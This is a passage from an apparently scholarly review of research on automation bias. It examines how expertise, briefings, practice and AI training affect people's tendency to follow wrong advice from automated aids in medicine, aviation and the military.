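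The remaining 5-point gap between students and radiographers in the radiography study is weak evidence. It rests on 53 final decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. Rainey and colleagues also averaged accuracy over examinations, some of which only a few people had judged. If the individual decisions are pooled instead, accuracy falls by 6.4 points for students and 4.1 for radiographers, a gap of about 2 points. The difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant.

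There is firmer evidence that the students were more suggestible in general. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, they reported changing their minds 33 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for radiographers, a statistically significant difference. These figures include changes for the better as well as for the worse.

Trust may explain part of the difference. During the test, students rated their trust in the AI at 3.5 out of 5 on average, and radiographers at 3.0. Rainey and colleagues also assumed that the radiographers were older. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations, so participants had reason to doubt it. A more accurate system might have misled both groups more often.

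### Trainees and laypeople

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest difference in error rates. In the study, 21 clinicians, 11 of whom had completed their medical training, read children's records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. Each clinician judged two cases alone and two with software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, the fully trained clinicians were right two-thirds of the time, while the trainees were never right.

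Those percentages come from only ten decisions. Trainees got all four of theirs wrong, and trained clinicians got four of their six right. If the two groups were equally good and every decision were independent, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant result, but it combines this difference with one in the opposite direction. When the suggestion was correct, trainees were right in 11 of 16 decisions and trained clinicians in 9 of 16.

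One of the two cases with a wrong suggestion was also flawed. The software suggested that a child called River did not have autism, but the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the notes saying that River was autistic. Four of the six decisions by trained clinicians concerned River, and two of those were right. Both trainees who saw River with the software were wrong. Without the software, three of four trainees judged River correctly, and neither of the two trained clinicians did. The study has too few decisions per case to rule out either a very large effect of training or no effect.

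The trained clinicians were also more confident than the trainees, with and without the software. Their greater confidence could have made them quicker to overrule its suggestions, whether or not they had better grounds to.

A gap as wide as the one in the autism study is more plausible between clinicians and people with no medical training. In *Nature Medicine*, Xu, Ghassemi, Daneshjou and colleagues tested both groups on images of skin disease with several forms of AI advice. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that the non-experts trusted the AI's written explanations whether they were right or wrong, but that wrong advice did not mislead the primary-care clinicians.

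Xu's explanation is that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's reasoning against it, while non-experts use that reasoning to form an opinion. Two other findings fit this account. The people who deferred most to the AI performed worst without it, and people deferred more when they saw the AI's explanation before making their own diagnosis. If Xu is right, experts are protected by already having their own answer, so they should lose some of that protection when they have no idea what the diagnosis is.

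However, the two groups had different tasks. Non-experts decided whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had the harder job of listing the diseases that could explain an image. A wrong suggestion may be more or less tempting when there are only two possible answers than when there are many. The comparison between airline pilots and students in different simulators has the same weakness. Clinicians and laypeople also differ in education, professional responsibility and probably how often they have seen a confident diagnosis turn out to be wrong. Zewe gives no error rates, so the study supports the direction of the difference but not its size.

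### Cadets and pilots

The military provides a much larger sample. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. The members of the public came from nine countries, were 25 or under and had attended university. Participants first answered alone, then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong.

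In the easier rounds, where all three features were visible, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include trials in which the advice was correct. When the researchers analysed only the wrong-advice trials and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, the public followed the wrong advice 18.2 percent of the time and the cadets 8.3 percent. The cadets' error rate was therefore about 10 percentage points lower, or 54 percent lower in relative terms.

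With this many participants, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets, don't overlap.

The true difference in susceptibility may be even larger. Wrong advice can make people switch from a right answer to a wrong one only if they were right to begin with, and the public probably started with fewer right answers. In five practice rounds, the public identified 52 percent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, while the cadets identified 77 percent. If each group was as accurate in the later rounds as in practice, the public abandoned about 35 percent of their correct answers and the cadets about 11 percent.

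But the practice scores also suggest that the gap may have arisen because many members of the public were guessing. Someone who is guessing has no reason to stick to an answer and might change it on anyone's advice. Many members of the public may not have understood the task or cared about it, whereas the cadets were earning a small amount of course credit. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five rounds measure a person's ability only roughly.

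The cadets differed from the public in many other ways. Seventy-two percent were male, compared with 43 percent of the public sample, and 59 percent had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36 percent. They scored about twice as high on knowledge of AI. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, and by then AI tools were far more familiar. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences but not for the year or the participants' countries.

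The cadets are also an uncertain test of experience. They were students in their early twenties, not seasoned officers, and everyone learned the rules for recognising the aircraft during the survey itself. Their military training, some teaching about AI, or the qualities that got them into West Point could have made them more careful. The study is good evidence that some groups are much harder to mislead than others, but weaker evidence that years of practice at a task make people harder to mislead.

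Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, compared people at different stages of the same military career. They put 37 student pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators from French fighter squadrons through a simulated attack on a ground target. In each of 64 trials, a human ground controller and an AI-equipped drone supplied conflicting images of the target. Participants saw a reliability figure for each source, between 20 and 90 percent, and had five seconds to choose an image.

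The researchers had predicted that older and more experienced operational crews would favour the AI. But when the two sources were equally reliable, the crews chose the human's image 71 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the students, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

This result measures preference between two aids, not error. The researchers matched each pair of images so that both fitted the description of the target and neither was more likely to attract a choice. Picking the AI's image was therefore not a mistake, so the 11-point difference can't be converted into a wrong-aid error rate. The result also can't show whether participants would check a source's claim against independent evidence, because they had only the two images and the reliability figures.

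The operational crews seemed to make somewhat better use of those figures. When the human was more reliable, they chose the human's image 89 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for students. When the AI was more reliable, they chose the AI's image 72 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for students, but this difference was not statistically significant. A general distrust of machines would not explain this pattern, because it would have made the crews less willing to choose the AI even when it was more reliable.

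All 74 participants were men, but the groups' average ages differed (23.8 and 37.9). The operational crews had also flown real missions of this kind, while the students knew them only in theory. Marchand and colleagues suggest that the crews may have judged the risks differently as a result. The crews' preference for the human controller could also reflect familiarity with the people who do that job, rather than greater caution about AI.

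## Why the studies disagree

When the aid was wrong, the most experienced readers made 59 percent fewer errors than the least experienced in the aneurysm study and 23 percent fewer in the eardrum study. In the cockpit study, every pilot obeyed the false fire warning, regardless of seniority. Small samples and different tasks explain some of the variation. But results would also vary widely if expertise helped people with one part of catching an aid's error and not with another.

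### Two routes to a commission error

A person can follow wrong advice because she didn't check it fully. She can also look at everything that contradicts the advice and accept it anyway. Every commission error takes one of these two routes, so its probability is a sum:

P(error) = P(incomplete check) × P(accepts | incomplete check) + P(full check) × P(accepts | full check)

The bar means "given", so the last term is the chance that someone who has checked everything still accepts the wrong advice. Domain expertise should lower that chance, because an expert understands the evidence better. It doesn't necessarily change how often she checks, which also depends on habit, time pressure and how reliable the aid has been for her.

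In an invented example, an automated aid gives wrong advice, and everyone who skips part of the check accepts it. Among people who complete the check, novices still accept the advice 50 percent of the time and experts 10 percent.

| | Novices' error rate | Experts' error rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone checks fully 40% of the time | 80% | 64% | 20% |
| Everyone checks fully 90% of the time | 55% | 19% | 65% |

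Although the experts are equally skilled in both rows, researchers who studied the first workplace would report that expertise protects people only a little, while those who studied the second would report that it protects them a lot. If the experts in the first workplace had grown used to a good aid and checked only 20 percent of the time, they would err in 82 percent of cases, slightly more often than the novices. Real experts would probably do better, since some bad advice looks wrong to them before they check it.

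Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch counted the errors on each route in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). They used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system, which regulates oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. An alarm then comes on, and the operator has to identify the fault and order the right repair. Meanwhile, she must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

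Tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds, so the log shows which readings each operator opened. Confirming a diagnosis takes two to four readings, and for the hardest faults the operator must also intervene in the system and watch what happens.

The participants were 56 engineering students, who trained on the simulation and passed a test before the experiment. Fourteen worked without an aid throughout. The other 42 had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and in some versions also planned or carried out the repair. The experimenters told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. During the experiment, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

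Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, while only 1 of the 14 without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Of the 18, 7 had checked incompletely and 11 had opened every reading they needed. The first group accounts for 17 percentage points of the 43 percent error rate, and the second for 26.

Even among students who checked fully, at least 31 percent accepted the wrong diagnosis. Eleven students checked fully and still accepted it, and 24 caught the error. The share is 11 of 35 if all 24 had checked fully, and higher if some had checked only partially.

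Time was what separated those who caught the error from those who didn't. While the aid was right, both groups spent about equally long on each reading. When the readings contradicted the aid, the students who caught the error slowed down, and the others kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues conclude that many of the 11 looked without seeing, much as a driver can look straight at a road sign and not take it in. They think poor knowledge an unlikely cause, because the students were well trained and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. (In a second experiment the errors again divided almost evenly, with 6 after incomplete checks and 5 after full ones.)

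These 11 students don't fit neatly into either the weak or the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, because they consulted the contrary evidence but apparently never realized it was contrary.

Since all the students had the same training, the experiment can't show which route expertise affects. Two studies of pilots cited by Manzey and colleagues are more informative. Schriver and colleagues (2008) found that expert pilots paid more attention to the relevant cues when something had failed, and that people who did so made more accurate decisions. The 11 students failed to slow down in this way. But Sarter and colleagues (2007) found that pilots in a simulator could look at the display showing the automation's mode and still make an error about the mode. Expertise seems to reduce how often people look at information without taking it in, but not to eliminate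 the problem.

The balance between the routes also varies across experiments. In two earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues that used a similar simulation, 21 and 75 percent of participants, respectively, followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not checked it properly.

However, differences in checking can't fully explain the disagreement. In the eardrum study, participants diagnosed every image alone before they saw the AI's answer, so all of them had examined the evidence. Under the two-route account, expertise should have had its full effect there, yet experienced physicians abandoned their correct diagnoses only about a fifth less often than students.

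### Cases an expert can judge alone

One reason may be that the eardrum images on which the aid gave wrong advice were hard, and experts have little basis for overruling an aid when they are unsure of the answer. Expertise might therefore protect people well, but only on cases they can judge independently and in work that resembles their own.

The studies reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* broadly fit this idea. Nine of them found automation bias and four did not. Of those that found it, five recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others recruited people with relevant knowledge, such as medical students, but gave them unfamiliar work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three gave experts realistic tasks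 and found much weaker evidence of bias. (This breakdown adds up to ten studies, not nine.) All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

The two studies that gave participants unfamiliar work are the most useful here, because they separate knowledge of a field from practice at a task. Their results suggest that a medical education offers little protection against automation bias in work that doctors don't normally do. But the participants also had little reason to care about the labels, so boredom could explain the result just as well as lack of practice could. Counting the studies that did and didn't find bias can also mislead, because experts are hard to recruit and a small study can easily miss a bias that exists.

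The studies also asked different types of question. Most of those that found bias asked for forecasts, such as whether someone would reoffend. An expert can check a suggested fracture against the X-ray, but a patient's file doesn't show whether she will be well in a year. Difficulty matters even within one type of question. According to the survey, people may ignore both the aid and its explanations when the data point clearly one way, and rely on them more when the data conflict. Experts will therefore tend to seem easier to mislead in studies that use borderline cases than in studies that use clear ones. Only one of the studies reported its mix of clear and borderline cases, so readers usually can't correct for this difference.

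The main evidence that experts can make these errors even in familiar work comes from pilots. In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), described by Manzey and colleagues, pilots used an automated aid to handle ice on either the wings or the tail. When the aid was wrong, they did worse than pilots without one, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid gave instructions than when it only showed where the ice was.

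Perhaps it matters whether experts form their own judgment, not just whether they could. De Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025), in *Can Less Be More?*, compared two aids that differ in this respect. One recommended a diagnosis and treatment and explained its reasons. The other let users propose diagnoses and treatments themselves and showed the evidence for each, without recommending one over the others. Eleven physicians and 10 medical students used both aids on real cases of broken forearms in children. In 3 of the 12 cases, the experimenters had made the aid miscalculate how far the bone was displaced, which led it to support the wrong treatment.

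On those cases, the students did worse with the aid that let them test their own ideas than with the one that made a recommendation, while the physicians did slightly better when testing their own ideas. This would fit if only people with sound ideas benefit from testing them. But the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and with 21 participants the experiment could have detected only a very large one. The result also concerns only the difference between the two aids, so it doesn't show how much less often the physicians erred overall.

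De Vries and colleagues point to a similar contrast in a study of airport baggage screening by Chavaillaz and colleagues. Experienced screeners appeared to use the aid to confirm what they already suspected, while novices used it as a guide. Xu offered a similar explanation for why wrong advice misled laypeople but not clinicians in the skin-disease experiment. The idea is plausible and has some support from several studies, but none has tested it with enough experts to settle the matter.

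### Resisting wrong advice and using correct advice

An expert may reject wrong advice because she can tell it is wrong or because she distrusts the aid in general. To tell which, researchers must also count how often she rejects correct advice.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) report two odds ratios for four experiments in which clinicians answered alone, saw an AI system's advice and then answered again. The first rises when people give up right answers after wrong advice, and the second rises when they stick to wrong answers despite correct advice. The paper gives the total number of clinicians as 330, but the samples it describes add up to 314.

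In the experiment on electrocardiograms, 21 medical professionals classified 20 traces with an aid that was right 70 percent of the time. On the first ratio, the novices scored 0.62 and the experts 0.13, so the experts look much harder to mislead. On the second, however, the novices scored 0.51 and the experts 3.80. Together with the rates at which people changed their answers, these ratios imply roughly the following:

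| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given up after wrong advice | 39% | 13% |
| Wrong answers corrected after correct advice | 64% | 23% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 45% | 64% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 63% | 67% |

The experts accepted both wrong and correct advice about a third as often as the novices did. They seem to have been generally reluctant to change their minds, and nothing in these figures suggests they were better at telling good advice from bad. The aid raised the novices' accuracy by 18 percentage points, almost to the experts' level, and the experts' by only 3.

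The evidence is also stronger for the drawback of the experts' reluctance than for its benefit. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the second ratio are far apart, at 0.31 to 0.84 for novices and 1.71 to 8.42 for experts. The intervals for the first ratio overlap, at 0.26 to 1.48 for novices and 0.04 to 0.41 for experts, so the experts' greater resistance to wrong advice could more easily be due to chance.

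The experts had less reason than the novices to defer to the aid. When only the aid or the clinician was right, the aid was right in about 80 percent of cases for novices and 59 percent for experts. Even so, if the experts had followed advice as readily as the novices did, they would have lost more of their right answers but corrected many more wrong ones, and finished at about 71 percent correct instead of 67. At these rates of following advice, the experts' more cautious approach gives better results only if the aid is right in fewer than about 39 percent of such disagreements.

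The trade-off was much smaller in the largest of the four experiments, in which 274 specialists and trainees judged short videos from bowel examinations with an aid that was right 80 percent of the time. After wrong advice, specialists abandoned about 18 percent of their right answers and trainees about 23 percent. After correct advice, specialists corrected about 35 percent of their wrong answers and trainees about 38 percent. Both differences are in the same direction as in the electrocardiogram experiment, but the confidence intervals for specialists and trainees overlap on both measures. Because of its sample size, the video experiment is better evidence than the electrocardiogram experiment of how much specialists and trainees typically differ.

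The 12 radiologists who read knee scans were almost impossible to mislead, with a first ratio of just 0.02, because they changed their answers in only 6 percent of decisions. Their second ratio was 6.94, the highest of the four experiments. (The fourth experiment, on spinal X-rays, had seven participants, too few to compare levels of expertise.)

The experiments may have exaggerated this stubbornness, because all four made clinicians commit to an answer before they saw the advice. People who have just written down a diagnosis may feel they should defend it. However, the survey of explainable-AI studies cites evidence that people make better use of an aid when they form their own view first. Experts will probably accept more advice, both good and bad, if their hospital's software shows it together with the image.

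Not every study found that experts distrusted the aid. When the AI was the more reliable source, the operational French aircrews chose its image at least as readily as the students did. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public, but they were not similarly better at accepting correct advice, so their result is harder to attribute to discernment alone. Much of the disagreement about expertise may arise because some studies score only the aid's mistakes, and a group that rarely changes its mind will look well protected in those studies.

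### When checking isn't worth the effort

So far, an unchecked error has counted as a failing. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people supervise machines, objected to this, notably in a 2000 paper with Toshiyuki Inagaki. An operator with several things to watch can't watch them all at once, and she should look least often at those that seldom go wrong. If a reliable aid fails while she is rightly attending to something else, she will miss the failure without being careless. In Moray's view, researchers can call her complacent only if she checks less often than an ideal operator would.

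In its simplest form, the argument is that a check is worth making when

chance that the aid is wrong × cost of the error > cost of the check

If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a check takes a minute, a user must spend almost 17 hours on checks for each error she catches, assuming that a check always reveals the error. That time is worthwhile if the error could kill a patient, but not if it would only put a form in the wrong folder. A user who sensibly never checks the folder will have an error rate of 100 percent on the cases where the aid is wrong.

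Moray's objection could explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Experimenters need errors to study, so they often use aids that are wrong far more frequently than a hospital or airline would tolerate. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 50 suggestions wrong, and Kücking and colleagues made half of theirs wrong. Participants who begin to suspect such an aid have good reason to check it. Professional pilots, however, come to the simulator after years of using automation that seldom failed. If they check less than a newcomer would, they may be applying what they know about the automation, and their high error rates would then be weak evidence about their skill.

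The AutoCAMS students limited their checking in a fairly sensible way. Over time they stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, and kept opening about 93 percent of the essential ones. They also checked less thoroughly when a check took more work, completing 98 percent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91 percent for the hardest.

One reply to Moray is to accept his standard and measure people against it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model of ideal monitoring in a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify looking less. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constantly and highly reliable automation monitored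 less efficiently. But their monitoring improved over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse. The result therefore supports the claim that people fall short of the ideal, but it does not show that growing trust in the aid is the reason. It also depends on the penalties the model assigns to looking too often or too seldom, which may differ in a real cockpit.

The 11 AutoCAMS students who checked fully and still erred are harder for Moray to explain. They had already opened every reading, so a wish to save that effort can't explain why they followed the wrong diagnosis. An ideal operator also wouldn't save effort by opening the readings without thinking about them, because that takes most of the effort of a real check and has none of the benefit.

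The objection is also weak where a check is quick and an error would be serious. A pilot can compare an engine-fire warning with the engine's other indications in seconds, and could lose the aircraft by shutting down the wrong engine, so the check is worthwhile even if the chance of a false warning is small.

Moray's argument affects whether we should blame people for their errors, but it doesn't change how many they make. A nurse's decision not to check a dose may be reasonable on average, but a patient can still get the wrong dose. The argument does affect how much we can expect expertise to help. If people skip a check because it finds too little to justify the time, greater skill will reduce their errors only if it also makes the check faster.

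## Warnings, instruction and ordinary practice

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They drew on studies in which people were told about the problem or given extra practice, but no trainer deliberately made the aid fail. Their conclusion leaves open whether training can make errors less frequent. An airline might pay for a course that cut commission errors by a third, even if it did not prevent them all.

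### What a briefing changed

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports that, in the main experiment on briefings, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The original data, in Skitka's final report to NASA, support the article. The review, however, treats the experiment as evidence that instruction brought no benefit.

Of the 144 students in the experiment, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. During four simulated flights, the aid gave 6 false directives and failed to announce 6 events. Every student heard beforehand that the aid was imperfect, but the rest of the briefing varied:

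| Briefing | What the students heard | False directives followed, out of 6 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | They could check directives against the gauges and map | 3.84 | 64% |
| Must verify | They must check every directive | 3.31 | 55% |
| Automation bias | They must check every directive; people over-rely on aids; what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them | 2.59 | 43% |

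Students who received the automation-bias briefing followed about a third fewer false directives than those who received the normal briefing, a difference of 21 percentage points. The averages and standard deviations imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 35 points, so the true benefit could be slight or large.

The evidence for this result is weaker than the NASA report suggests. The report gives an F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, of 12.80. With 32 individuals or pairs per briefing, the published averages and standard deviations give an F of only about 3.8. The variation between groups alone is about 12.6, so the report may have printed that number instead of F. Chance alone would produce an F of 3.8 or more about 3 percent of the time, so the briefings probably made a difference.

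But the corrected figure doesn't support another of the report's claims, that the automation-bias briefing worked better than the order to verify. Those two groups differed by 0.72 errors, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that the fullest briefing beat the normal one, but not which part of it helped. The explanation of the errors may have produced most of the benefit, or the explanation and the order to verify may each have helped a little.

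Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion is correct if "prevent" means "eliminate", because even the best-briefed students followed 43 percent of the false directives, but it is too strong if it means that instruction has no effect on commission errors.

The experiment can't show the effect of a basic warning, because even the normal briefing included one. Skitka also counted only omission and commission errors, so the table can't show whether the briefings led students to ignore correct directives.

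Neither a partner nor an on-screen reminder reduced the errors. In each pair, the co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the displays but also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and so was often busy. The reminder was the word "Verify", which half the student participants saw with every directive, correct or false. It therefore did not indicate which directives needed checking, and they may soon have stopped noticing it.

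### Why omission errors are harder to reduce

Students missed an average of 1.85 of the 6 unannounced events, or 31 percent, and the briefings made no statistically significant difference. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful reduction. The students varied so much that a briefing would have had to prevent about half of these omission errors for the difference to reach significance.

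Still, there is good reason to expect instruction to help less with omission errors. A false directive appears on the screen at a particular moment, and a student who remembers the briefing can check it then. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts her to check, so she must keep looking at the gauges and map throughout the flight while also following a moving target with a joystick. Even if she accepts the briefing completely, her attention may settle on the target.

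Another of Skitka's experiments suggests that people use contradictory information sensibly when they can't overlook it. Seventy students imagined they were pilots who had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer advised them to shut down engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varying between them. In one version, the computer was right 50 percent of the time and the gauges 80 percent, and the nearest airport was far away.

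Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka took this as evidence that people made commission errors in the flying task because they didn't look at the gauges, not because they looked and then discounted them.

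That explanation can't cover every case. In the AutoCAMS life-support simulation, 11 students opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. The engine scenario also removed most of the difficulty of checking, because its students were told explicitly about the conflict and had nothing else to do. But if Skitka is even partly right, a briefing on an aid's reliability will help only if it also gets people to look at the other information available.

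### Students and professional pilots

A parallel study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) tested 48 experienced pilots and found no measurable benefit from either instruction or prompts to verify. It is the most relevant evidence for an airline, but it was too small to be conclusive.

According to Skitka's NASA report, the pilots flew only in two-person crews, so 48 pilots would make 24 crews, or eight for each of the three briefings if the researchers divided them equally. If instruction helped pilots as much as it helped students, relative to how much individuals varied, comparing eight crews with eight would produce a statistically significant difference only about 29 percent of the time. For the somewhat smaller effect that statisticians conventionally call moderate, the figure would be about 15 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting the students' effect would have required about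 29 crews per briefing, or 116 pilots to compare just two briefings.

The null result was therefore likely whether or not the instruction worked. It does count against a very large effect, since a briefing that nearly eliminated the errors would probably have produced a detectable difference even with 24 crews.

Some evidence also suggests that professionals really do benefit less. In *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) review attempts to reduce other biases, including a study by Lehner and colleagues. Participants working on an intelligence problem had to list competing hypotheses and the evidence for each. This made them less likely to favour evidence that fitted their existing beliefs, but only if they had no experience of intelligence analysis.

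In one experiment, students who felt accountable for their accuracy or overall performance checked the aid more often and made fewer errors, including omission errors, without taking longer to respond. Unlike the automation-bias briefing, accountability gave them a reason to stay alert throughout the flight.

Holding professional pilots accountable in the same way had no significant effect. The experimenters told one group that they would monitor its use of the automation and ask the pilots to justify it in an interview. They told the other group that the data-collection computer had broken down, and pointed the video camera away from those pilots. The two groups performed about equally well. Pilots who already felt accountable did make fewer errors, as Mosier had found, so Mosier and colleagues suggest that airlines need to build this attitude into their culture rather than impose it.

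Professional pilots may have less to learn from a briefing, because they already know that automation can fail and that they are responsible for the flight. Students may not know either of these things. If so, the reduction of a third in Skitka's experiment is a better guide to the effect of instructing novices who are new to an aid than to the effect of a captain's annual refresher course. But the studies of pilots are too small to show that the difference between students and professionals is real.

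Mosier and colleagues conclude more broadly that warning people about a bias isn't enough to eradicate it. Feedback on people's own decisions has had some success, and so has training that shows them their predictable errors and lets them practise a different way of deciding.

### More practice without special training

If people know what to do but fail to do it, more practice might help. Singh and colleagues tested this with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a flight simulation in which participants keep a target centred, manage fuel and watch the engine instruments for malfunctions, all at the same time. In the automated version, a computer detects and corrects most engine malfunctions, and the participant must catch the ones it misses.

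*Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) reviews several of these experiments. In one, by Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman, participants practised all three tasks by hand for either 30 or 60 minutes before the computer took over the engine instruments. The extra half-hour did not reduce complacency. In a later experiment, participants with longer manual practice caught somewhat more of the computer's failures, but the difference could have been due to chance.

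Manual practice may have taught people a skill they already had. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, 16 participants had only the engine instruments to watch and caught most of the computer's failures. Detection got worse when tracking and fuel management competed for attention. An hour of practice makes people better at recognising a malfunction, but it doesn't make them look for one once a computer has taken over the job.

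Doubling the time people practiced with the automation running made little difference in one study to how many of its failures they caught. Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, gave 80 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of practice. In the test that followed, the 30-minute group caught 49.1 percent of the automation's failures and the 60-minute group caught 50.8 percent.

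This null result is more informative than the one for pilots. The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 8 points worse to 11 points better with longer practice, so a large benefit is unlikely, although the extra half-hour could still have prevented up to about a fifth of the misses. The longer practice did make people react faster and manage their fuel better, but it did not measurably improve their monitoring of the automation.

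The experimenters' instructions may have contributed to the low scores. The experimenters told participants to pay attention only to tracking and fuel management. They also said that the computer was imperfect and that participants should correct any malfunction it missed. A participant who followed the first instruction would have caught few failures, however much they had practiced.

How the computer performed mattered far more than how long participants practised. For half of them, it caught 87.5 percent of the malfunctions throughout the test. For the others, its reliability alternated every ten minutes between 87.5 and 56.25 percent. Participants caught 41 percent of the malfunctions it missed when its reliability was constant and 59 percent when it varied. But the computer with varying reliability also missed more malfunctions, so its users had more reminders that it could fail. If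 each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, as in earlier experiments, it missed 27 during the hour, compared with 12 when reliability was constant.

The timing of manual practice may matter too. In an experiment by Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy (1993), some participants took the engine instruments back from the computer for ten minutes midway through a session, and they caught more of the computer's failures after returning them. An hour of manual work before the session hadn't helped in the Singh experiments, so the benefit probably came from drawing people's attention back to the instruments rather than from added skill.

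Singh and colleagues found that general feedback on whether participants were performing well or badly made no difference to how many failures they caught. This is consistent with the success of feedback on people's own decisions, because a participant who learns that her score is low still doesn't know which malfunction she missed or where she was looking at the time.

Metzger and colleagues (2000) tried to train attention through variable-priority training, in which people practised several tasks at once while shifting the emphasis from one to another. Monitoring tended to improve, but the evidence was not strong enough to rule out chance. Of these forms of practice, variable-priority training most directly addresses the problem of competing tasks, so a larger trial would be worthwhile.

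### Courses on AI

Instruction in the flying experiments took minutes, while professional courses take much longer. But people can do well in a course without becoming harder to mislead. In a 2003 study by Casner, which Mosier and colleagues describe, student pilots had 18 hours of classroom teaching on cockpit automation. They then averaged between 82 and 91 percent on a written exam and a simulator flight. Those scores measured how well they understood the automation, not how often they would follow it when it was wrong.

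A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did measure errors among people who had taken a course. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual reference sources.

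The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive GPT-4o's unaltered suggestions and the other 22 to receive suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the results don't depend on how often GPT-4o, now an old model, makes mistakes.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9 percent and the group with flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free suggestions and 76.1 percent with flawed ones.

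These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound suggestions. If both groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three must have been twice as large as the overall difference. First-choice accuracy on cases with flawed suggestions would then be about 62 percent, and the wrong-aid error rate about 38 percent.

Some of the physicians may never have seen a false suggestion. According to NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors, only about 70 percent of them consulted ChatGPT. The error rate among those who read the flawed suggestions was therefore probably higher than 38 percent.

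The comparison also exaggerates the harm in one respect. Physicians in the other group received correct suggestions, which may have helped them, and there was no baseline group that diagnosed the cases without AI.

This trial can't show whether the AI course reduced errors, because all 44 physicians had taken it and the trial compared only flawed suggestions with sound ones. The physicians erred on 38 percent of the cases with flawed suggestions. If untrained physicians would have erred on 57 percent, the course cut errors by a third. If they would have erred on 38 percent, it had no effect, and if on 30 percent, it increased errors, perhaps by making physicians more comfortable with the tool. The trial does show that 20 hours of training don't make physicians immune to automation bias.

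Several related studies also don't measure the effect of the course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* is a trial with 60 participants, all trained. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests whether a nudge makes 72 physicians, all of whom also had AI training, examine the model's suggestions more carefully. If the nudge works, hospitals could add it to a course, but they still wouldn't know what effect the course itself has.

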